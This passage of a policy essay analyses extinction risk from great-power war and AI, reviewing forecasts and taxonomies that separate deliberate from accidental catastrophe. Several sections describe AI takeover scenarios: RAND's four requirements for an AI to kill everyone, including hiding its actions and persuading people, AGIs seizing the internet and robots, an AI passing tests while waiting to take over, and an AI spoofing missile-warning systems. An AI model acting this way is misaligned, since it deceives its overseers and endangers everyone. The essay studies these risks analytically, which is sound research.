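The surviving groups are very unlikely to all die out if their fates are independent. Suppose there are 80 groups and each has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that they all do is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. But the groups would share the same darkened sky, and perhaps the same diseases. Even a 2% chance of something that killed every group would raise the risk of extinction almost a hundredfold, and having many groups would not reduce that 2%.

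Her premise about supplies is also weaker after a famine. If a disease quickly killed 99% of people when the world had three months' worth of food in store, the survivors could in principle live on that food for 25 years, though much of it would spoil. In a famine, the victims eat the stores before they die. Survivors of a nuclear winter would therefore depend much more on finding new food quickly.

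Survivors of a world war might still have some of its weapons. Rodriguez discusses conflict among survivors, but it isn't clear whether her conclusion covers a second war fought with weapons of mass destruction. She deliberately leaves out extinction caused by a later, separate catastrophe or by centuries of stagnation. She calls the work a first step and not a decisive one.

The argument is convincing for a single disaster that ends. After Europeans reached the Americas, epidemics killed about 90% of the people who lived there, according to a study that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. The survivors have tens of millions of descendants. But conquerors also took most of their land and their states, which shows that a people can survive a catastrophe and still lose control of its future.

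### What would it take for an AI to kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND asked whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could succeed. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, tells how they tested it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

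| Route | What the AI would have to achieve | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Reach people everywhere with blast, fallout and cooling | Some people would probably survive |
| Engineered pandemic | Also kill the communities that isolated themselves | Plausible, but extremely hard |
| Heating the planet | Secretly arrange mass production of gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide | Plausible, but extremely hard |

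Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand would be enough to revive the species.

By any of these routes, the AI would need four things:

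- a goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on after the society that supported it had collapsed

RAND concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI had all four, but that someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain.

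The study is more informative about known dangers than unknown ones. A superintelligence might find an easy way to kill everyone even if three analysts can't. Vermeer also considers each route to extinction separately, but a pandemic would be harder to survive during a nuclear winter, when an isolated village might have to trade for food and risk infection.

A war between humans would probably not meet the fourth requirement. Vermeer writes that none of these extinctions could happen by accident, because somebody would have to keep killing after society had started to fall apart. Human armies are poorly suited to this because soldiers need food and fuel, officers have families, and governments usually want something left to govern. A war would probably stop, or fade into local fighting, long before it reached the last few million people. An AI that ran its own power stations and factories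 could keep killing after society collapsed.

### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 89 *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts in various fields argued in teams and could revise their forecasts. The institute also surveyed the public. In the tournament, a nuclear catastrophe meant that nuclear weapons killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would now be 830 million people, slightly less than a gigadeath.

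| Group | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 | Implied chance of extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| General experts on existential risk | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Public | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The last column is one median divided by the other, so it isn't any one person's estimate, and the nuclear figures come from only 13 specialists. Still, the implied chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill nearly everyone is below one in ten in every group of forecasters.

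The nuclear experts thought a catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction more than seven times as likely. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear war. Participants with low forecasts pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would target the tundra or small Pacific islands.

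The implied chances also rise over time. The superforecasters' figure is 0.2% for the period to 2030, 0.5% to 2050 and 1.9% to 2100. They may have expected larger arsenals or deadlier weapons, or allowed more time for humanity to die out after a war. But very small probabilities are hard to estimate, so the rise may not mean much.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 at 0.1%. His figure is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but it also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Other estimates for roughly the same period range from 0.005%, in a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, to 1.58%, an extrapolation by Michael Aird in 2021. The median in a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom was 1%.

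Stephen Clare estimates that an extinction-level war is about a third as likely as one that kills 800 million people. If he is right, a war near the gigadeath level is much more likely to cause human extinction than the tournament's nuclear figures imply. His estimates cover wars of every kind, so weapons other than nuclear ones might explain part of the difference.

The most thorough newer survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), doesn't cover extinction. In it, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, and a sample of the public gave 10%. The superforecasters' 1% is odd because those in the earlier tournament gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10%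 of humanity by 2050. That would be about eighty times as many deaths, so it should be less likely, even with five more years. The two surveys used different groups of people, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat any of these figures as precise.

### War as a risk factor

A war that most people survive could still ruin humanity's future, which is why Ord calls great-power war a risk factor. He measures its contribution as

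chance of existential catastrophe as things stand − chance of existential catastrophe if there were certain to be no such war

The same subtraction works for smaller risks. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. They put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, and thought an invasion would roughly double it. If one person held all these median views, their estimate of the risk without an invasion would have to be (5% − 0.25 × 10%) ÷ 0.75, or about 3.3%. The possibility of an invasion would then account for a third of the 5%.

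Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He guessed that this would fall by about a tenth, or more than one percentage point, if the great powers were certain not to fight. That reduction is over ten times the risk he assigned to nuclear war as a direct cause. His estimate is only a guess, but the direction seems right. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins similarly think that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's response to other threats.

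Survivors might fail to rebuild. Earlier generations have used up much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution could be slower than the first. But the survivors would have things the people of 1700 lacked, including ruined cities full of refined metal, far better crops, and books that explain how an engine works. A long delay seems more likely than permanent failure. Even a delay of 10,000 years would be short compared with a billion years, although it would leave more time for a second disaster to happen while humanity was weak.

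A victor might also impose a tyranny that never ends. Past tyrannies have ended when a ruler died, when soldiers refused to fire, or when a foreign army defeated them. After a world war, there might be no foreign army left. AI could watch the population, do the soldiers' work, and keep following a ruler's instructions after the ruler died. The war would help such a regime take power, since frightened people accept emergency powers and the winner would have a reason to disarm everyone else. It's still hard to be confident that any government would last for thousands of years, because rulers quarrel and machines break down.

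Weapons built for the war might outlast it. The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, but the weapons remained and set off a much larger arms race. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* warns that AI could speed up weapons development and lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. A war might end before anyone used such weapons, and several countries would still have them when the next crisis began.

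Finally, governments at war might abandon work on AI safety. An army that expected to lose next month would be unlikely to spend a year testing an AI. Inspections between enemies would stop, and researchers might move to weapons projects. A war could also supply two of the four things that RAND thinks an AI would need to cause extinction. A government might give the AI control of weapons and factories, and the government would certainly keep the work secret. If an AI escaped control during the war, people would be less able to notice and stop it than in peacetime.

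The combined risk of these outcomes can be worrying even if each one is unlikely. If each had a 5% chance of following a gigadeath war, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. The true figures could be much lower or higher, and no past war offers a good test.

### Weapons that would leave nobody

For a gigadeath war to be an extinction in itself, future weapons would have to differ from nuclear weapons in several ways.

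To end humanity, a war would have to kill everyone, including people in neutral countries, remote valleys and ships at sea. Nobody would fire missiles at a fishing village of 200 people, so the weapons would have to spread by themselves, change the whole planet's environment, or be machines that search for survivors.

To end humanity, the danger would also have to last longer than anyone could shelter from it. People in bunkers or on islands with three years of food would survive a poison that faded in two. Extinction would also require that no group had an effective defence, which rules out most weapons that their owners would want to use. A government would normally protect its own people before releasing something so deadly, so some of them would survive.

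So somebody would have to use the weapon despite expecting to die from it, or else misjudge what it would do. Herman Kahn considered deliberate use in *On Thermonuclear War*. His imaginary "Doomsday Machine" would be a very powerful deterrent because it would destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it once it was set off, and a failure would kill everyone. A mistake seems more plausible. A state might release a weapon that spreads by itself, believing that its vaccine works, and find out too late that the weapon has changed.

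De Garis's plant-eating molecular robots would meet several of these conditions, since they would copy themselves and leave even neutral countries without food. People might still find ways to destroy the robots or grow food indoors. An AI that needed no food or air would have less reason than any government to avoid using such a weapon, because it could expect to survive.

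## Should deliberate killing be analysed together with accidental failure?

Deliberate killing and accidental failure need to be studied separately, but anyone choosing a policy has to count the deaths from both. Making a missile-warning system more reliable and persuading a government not to fire its missiles are different jobs that need different specialists. However, a policy that makes one kind of disaster less likely can make the other more likely, and specialists who study only one kind may not notice.

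Most published classifications of AI risk separate intended harm from unintended harm. War is hard to place in nearly all of them, because people start wars on purpose and then often get results they didn't want.

### Error and terror

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Torres (2016) divides catastrophes caused by people or other agents into *error* and *terror*. In IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres credits the distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees and others. The two differ only in intent, so an error can kill as many people as an act of terror.

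Torres argues that anyone who set out to cause extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. This rules out nearly all governments and most terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. Extinction caused by a war between states would therefore normally be an error. Torres gives the example of a government that hopes to dominate its region or the world with nuclear missiles. It would launch them deliberately, but it would have to guess how many would force other countries to submit without causing a nuclear winter that kills everyone, and it could guess wrong.

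Far more people could destroy the world by mistake than would want to. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2016) imagined 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of accidentally pressing a button that destroys everything. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them presses it in a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

That result depends heavily on the number of buttons. With nine, one for each nuclear-armed country, the chance would be about 9% per decade. So the argument applies better to technologies that many people could obtain, such as tools for engineering viruses, than to a war between great powers, which only a few governments could start.

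Torres's later chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* classifies dangerous people by four possible aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. The classification therefore includes people who want a gigadeath war but not extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo nearly fit that description. It expected its members to survive a third world war, and Torres thinks it hoped to help start that war when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

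### Who meant to kill?

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill everyone or nearly everyone. They ask whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, who. They illustrate each answer with a story.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
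| States | Governments program drone fleets to attack when a rival crosses a line. Each counterattack crosses another line, and the resulting world war kills almost everyone. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a lethal disease and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse the destruction of humanity in simulated worlds until the plan works, and then carry it out. |
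| AI systems | Two AGIs seize the internet and many of the world's robots. People fight a war over whether to accept their rule, and the AGIs later exterminate the survivors. |

War appears in three of the five stories. Critch and Tsimerman classify the drone war as intentional even if each government meant to kill only some of its enemies. They base this on the legal idea of *transferred intent*, under which a murderer is also guilty of murdering the bystanders who die in the attack.

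Two of these stories are closer to de Garis's war than most recent writing is. In the story about AGIs, people kill a large part of humanity in a war over whether machines should rule them. In the story about companies, political parties side with either the robotics firms or the established order, and the firms already have fleets of robots that can fight. De Garis never explained convincingly how his Cosmists would get an army, and these fleets are a more plausible explanation than an asteroid. Critch and Tsimerman tell these stories to show that such events are possible, and they don't estimate how likely any of them is.

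Even the story in which nobody intends to kill includes some deliberate killing. When hungry people protest violently, the machines kill them as pests. Critch and Tsimerman could reply that most people die of starvation, not at the hands of the machines. But whoever covered the last farms with solar panels would presumably have known that the people who depended on those farms would starve.

Whether those deaths were intentional depends on the definition. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) call a harm intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. By that definition, a famine that everyone saw coming would be intentional, although Critch and Tsimerman use such a famine as their example of unintentional harm.

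The repository is an MIT database of risks listed in other classifications. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and Slattery and colleagues found enough detail to classify 1,480 of them by cause. They labelled 35% intentional and 35% unintentional, while the other 30% were unclear or could be either. They attributed 38% to human decisions, 42% to AI systems, and the other 20% to both or to no clear source.

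In the repository, about 23% of the risks involve humans causing harm intentionally, and about 20% involve AI systems causing it unintentionally. These match the two ways people often picture AI risk, as malicious people using sound machines or well-meaning people using faulty ones, but more than half of the risks fit neither.

The counts don't show which kind of harm is more likely or would kill more people. A risk gets into the database because somebody listed it, so biased hiring software counts as much as an engineered plague. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record how likely or severe the risks were, or how one affects another. Their database also has no category for war. A war between great powers could fall under weapons and mass harm, under competition between developers or states, or under the interaction of many AI systems, a subject that only 7% of the documents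 cover.

### Where does the danger come from?

Other schemes classify dangers by their source and treat intention as one source among several. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous AIs into eight categories, based on how they became dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. People might make an AI dangerous on purpose or by mistake, or it might become dangerous because of its environment or independently, by changing itself.

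Yampolskiy puts robot soldiers and cyber weapons among machines that people make dangerous on purpose. A military robot that becomes dangerous when hacked belongs in the same column but at the later stage. The environment column includes some very unlikely cases, such as a cosmic ray that flips the one bit responsible for an AI's friendliness. Yampolskiy mentions wars between AIs only in the conclusion, where he warns that they might be extremely dangerous to humanity.

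In this paper, Yampolskiy calls deliberately malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, yet the survey he wrote with Sotala in the same year set intended harm aside. The survey's narrower scope is therefore poor evidence that Sotala and Yampolskiy thought deliberate killing mattered less.

The scheme is hard to apply when people disagree about whose purposes count. Yampolskiy lists as a possible mistake an AI that does exactly what its makers wanted but that other people consider malevolent. His example is an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce religious law. He says Western countries would regard it as evil, and the Islamic State would say the same of a Western AI that enforced liberal democracy. In a war, nearly every weapon does what its makers wanted and seems malevolent to the other side. Yampolskiy says that telling a malevolent AI from a slightly better weapon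 is an important problem for the field.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also identifies four sources of danger: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), failures within organizations (accidental), and rogue AIs (internal). These headings are almost the same as Yampolskiy's, but "environment" here refers to competition rather than cosmic rays.

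This change matters for war, which Hendrycks and colleagues discuss mainly under the AI race rather than malicious use. They expect competitive pressure to lead armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons and AI-driven cyberattacks. An accident could then turn into a war faster than people could intervene. On their account, an enormous number of people could die in a war that nobody wanted and that no single accident fully explains.

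Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing risks into accident and misuse leaves out an important kind, which they called structural. They wrote that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, when someone misuses the system or it malfunctions, although earlier steps may offer better chances to prevent the harm.

Their main example is the First World War. European armies relied on railway timetables so tightly connected that a country had to mobilize quickly and completely or risk being too late. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they may have made the war more likely and much larger. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. AI could have a similar effect by making missile submarines easier to find, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

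Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a change in one person's behaviour would have made much difference. If any competent general in the same position would have given the same order, replacing the general won't help. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

This scheme suits an unwanted war between great powers better than the others, because it explains how governments that all prefer peace might still fight. It's less helpful for a war that a particular leader wants. For example, a different German leader might well not have invaded Poland in 1939.

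### Reasons to keep them apart

Unlike an ordinary fault, an enemy adapts. Suppose an automated defence system has ten flaws, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster by accident over the next decade. The total risk is about 9.6%, and it falls to 1% if engineers fix nine of the flaws. But an enemy who wants to cause the disaster needs only one flaw, so fixing nine achieves very little if he finds the tenth.

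Yampolskiy makes the related argument that an AI deliberately made malevolent is the hardest kind to defend against, because its designer can also give it every other kind of dangerous feature.

But some accidents adapt too. Yampolskiy also describes an AI that behaves well for years and passes every test while it waits for a chance to take over. If its makers wanted a harmless assistant, this is an accident from their point of view. But a tester who treats the AI like a faulty brake will miss the problem, because the AI is trying to pass. The argument from adaptation therefore supports separating clever opponents from simple faults, which isn't quite the same as separating intended harm from accidents.

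The remedies also differ, since deterrence and treaties don't work on software bugs. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the field, people who work on accidents try to make AI systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in new circumstances, while people who work on misuse consider limiting access or reviewing research before publication. Critch and Tsimerman think their categories call for different preventive measures, though they deliberately don't propose any.

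But if deliberate killing and accidental failure are separated because they need different remedies, then deliberate killing needs dividing as well. A threat of retaliation might deter a government that values its cities, but it would not deter a terrorist who wants everyone to die, including himself.

Some accidents also need non-technical remedies. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although its vision system had seemed to be at fault. Engineers had switched off emergency braking because they worried that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Hiring better engineers might have helped, but the company also had to stop rewarding such choices.

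The third difference is responsibility. Courts rightly punish murder more severely than carelessness. The distinction can also prevent accidents. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and not a crime. If investigators treated every mistake as a possible crime, pilots would report fewer of them, and other pilots would repeat them. AI companies might similarly be more open about dangerous failures if honest reports didn't lead to prosecution.

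Many disasters fall somewhere between crime and bad luck. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* describes a large class of possible catastrophes caused by negligence rather than intent, and places them between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that calling something an accident doesn't always excuse anyone, since people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face also falls between accident and misuse, since it accuses the company of carelessness.

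Responsibility is a good reason to separate deliberate killing from accidental failure in court, but a weaker one when deciding what to prevent, because a catastrophe with no culprit can kill as many people as a deliberate one.

### Reasons to count them together

People who survive a nuclear war need food whether the war was deliberate or accidental. Anyone deciding how much to spend on shelters, or on crops that need little sunlight, should therefore add the chance of a deliberate war to the chance of an accidental one. Counting only one understates the value of these preparations.

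A race between AI developers can make both deliberate killing and accidental failure more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from the premise that AI carries several independent risks of catastrophe and that policy should try to avoid them all. A country that builds an AGI it can control still has to worry that someone will use it to dominate the world. The essay also points out that a country's decision to race affects how likely its rival is to race. An American government that cut safety tests to save time could therefore increase the risk of an accident in China as well as at home.

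Separate analyses can undervalue measures that reduce both dangers. Suppose a treaty to slow the race would cut the risk of an accident and the risk of war by two percentage points each. One ministry handles accidents and another handles war, and each will accept the treaty's drawbacks only if its own risk falls by at least three points. Both reject the treaty, although it would have reduced the total risk by four points.

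Fear of war can also lead people to accept a risk of accidents. Bob Work, a former American deputy secretary of defence whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, knew that autonomous weapons could fail dangerously. He still thought the United States might adopt them if its enemies did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

Measures against one danger can make the other worse. Nuclear planners have for decades called this the *always/never dilemma*. A nuclear weapon should always work when a legitimate leader orders its use, and never otherwise. More locks and checks help with "never", but they might stop a country from retaliating, which could encourage an enemy to attack. Automatic retaliation helps with "always", but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

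With AI too, measures that prevent accidents can help people who intend harm, and measures that stop those people can make accidents more likely. If a company publishes how its safety measures work, outsiders can find mistakes in them, but attackers can study them too. Better control over an AI makes accidents less likely but may also give a dictator a more obedient weapon. Secrecy keeps a model from criminals, but also from independent testers. None of these measures is necessarily a bad idea, but choosing well requires weighing their risks as well as their benefits.

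### Cases on the line

Intended and accidental deaths are hard to separate, as four kinds of war show. The table applies three of the schemes' definitions to these wars, assuming that each killed nearly everyone.

| How the war starts | Torres | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Critch and Tsimerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm | Error | Accident and structure | Intentional, by states |
| A strike on a rival's AI project, from fear of an accident | Error | Structure | Intentional, by states |
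| An AI tricks two states into fighting | Terror, by the AI | Accident, if nobody wanted the AI to do this | Intentional, by states |
| A state knowingly deploys an unsafe weapon | Error | Structure, if rivals pushed it to do so | Intentional, if the weapon had orders to kill anyone |

**A false alarm.** Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story of a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American warships dropped small depth charges to force it to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, so its crew didn't know whether a world war had begun. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the captain and the political officer both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, talked the captain out of it. Arkhipov was aboard only by chance. (Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing.)

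The officers would have fired on purpose because of a mistaken belief, so prevention could target either the mistake or the decision to fire. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years and a 2% chance of firing in response to each. The chance of war is then 0.2% a year, or about 15% over 80 years. Better sensors that halved the number of false alarms would reduce this to about 8%. So would an agreement that gave leaders more time to think, if it halved the chance that they fired. Someone who studied only sensors or only decisions would miss one of these ways to reduce the risk.

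A government might bomb a rival's laboratory because it thinks the rival is about to lose control of an AI. The bombing would be deliberate, but the motive would be fear of an accident, so safety research could help prevent war as well as accidents.

The country that meant to kill may not be the one that attacked first. A government might bomb the building at night after a warning, hoping that nobody would die. If its rival answered with nuclear missiles, the intent to kill would be the rival's. Critch and Tsimerman's label would be correct, but it would explain little about how the war started or how to prevent it.

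Torres suggests that a superintelligence might send false signals to early-warning systems to make states launch nuclear weapons at each other. The AI would intend the war, but its makers might not have intended it. Each government would believe it was defending itself.

Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario into the first category it fits so that the categories don't overlap, and their list puts states before AI. If an AI tricked two governments into a war, the war would count as intentional killing by states because both governments meant to kill, and the classification would not record the AI's role. An investigator who relied only on that classification would recommend better diplomacy and leave the AI running. Diplomacy might still help, since two governments that could quickly compare sensor data would be harder to trick.

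Suppose a country expects to lose a war and releases an AI weapon that it thinks has a 10% chance of getting out of control and killing everyone. It doesn't want that to happen, but it would hardly be surprised if it did. The MIT definitions depend on whether an outcome was expected or unexpected, which is hard to decide when the chance was 10%. The legal term *recklessness*, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, fits this case better.

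James Miller's point about the losing side in a war applies here. If the government faces a 50% chance of destruction without the weapon, a 10% chance with it could seem like an improvement. People in neutral countries would face the 10% risk without getting that benefit. Engineers could help by making the weapon safer, but only if they had enough time. A government that felt safer without the weapon would also have less reason to release it.

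### One policy, two dangers

The conflict between the two dangers is sharpest for a worldwide ban on superintelligence that governments enforce with bombs, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ban would cut the risk of a serious AI accident from 10% to 4% and raise the risk of a major war from 2% to 12%. Half of these accidents would kill all 8.3 billion people, and the other half would kill nobody. A war would kill 3 billion people on average, and 2% of wars would kill everyone.

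Without the ban, the chance of extinction is

(10% × 0.5) + (2% × 0.02) = 5.04%

and with it, the chance is

(4% × 0.5) + (12% × 0.02) = 2.24%

Expected deaths without the ban are

(10% × 0.5 × 8.3 billion) + (2% × 3 billion) = 0.475 billion

and with it, they are

(4% × 0.5 × 8.3 billion) + (12% × 3 billion) = 0.526 billion

(The sums ignore the small chance that an accident and a war both happen.)

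| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Expected deaths | 0.48 billion | 0.53 billion |
| Chance of at least a billion deaths, if every war kills that many | 7% | 14% |

The ban more than halves the chance of extinction, but it raises expected deaths by about 50 million and doubles the chance that at least a billion people die. Whether it's a good policy depends on which of these three measures matters most.

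Specialists working separately could easily miss this. A team that studied only accidents would correctly find that the ban cuts expected accident deaths by 249 million, and would recommend it. A team that studied only war would oppose the ban after finding, also correctly, that it adds 300 million expected war deaths and makes extinction through war six times as likely.

The two teams could work separately and still find the right answer by adding their results, as long as they studied the same ban, measured the same things, and neither danger affected the other. But if a war would make governments abandon the ban and rush to build AI weapons, the accident team would need to know how likely the war was before it could estimate the risk of an accident.

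The conclusion about expected deaths also depends on a small difference in the estimated risk of war. With the other numbers unchanged, the ban would save lives on average if it raised that risk to 10% instead of 12%. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a war to within two percentage points, so a government that cared only about expected deaths could not be confident whether the ban would help.

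The result for extinction is much more robust, because so few of the wars in the example kill everyone. A war can also ruin humanity's future without killing everyone, but even if a fifth of the wars ended in extinction or some other permanent ruin, the ban would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from 5.4% to 4.4%. It would stop reducing that chance only if about 30% of the wars ended that way.

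But someone who cared only about preventing extinction would choose the ban even if it made war certain. The chance of extinction would then be 4%, compared with 5% without the ban, but the war would kill 3 billion people on average. This is a very uncomfortable conclusion, though a person who gave enormous weight to future generations might accept it, probably reluctantly.

Counting only expected deaths has the opposite problem. It treats a 5% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 415 million people, a ranking Parfit would have rejected.
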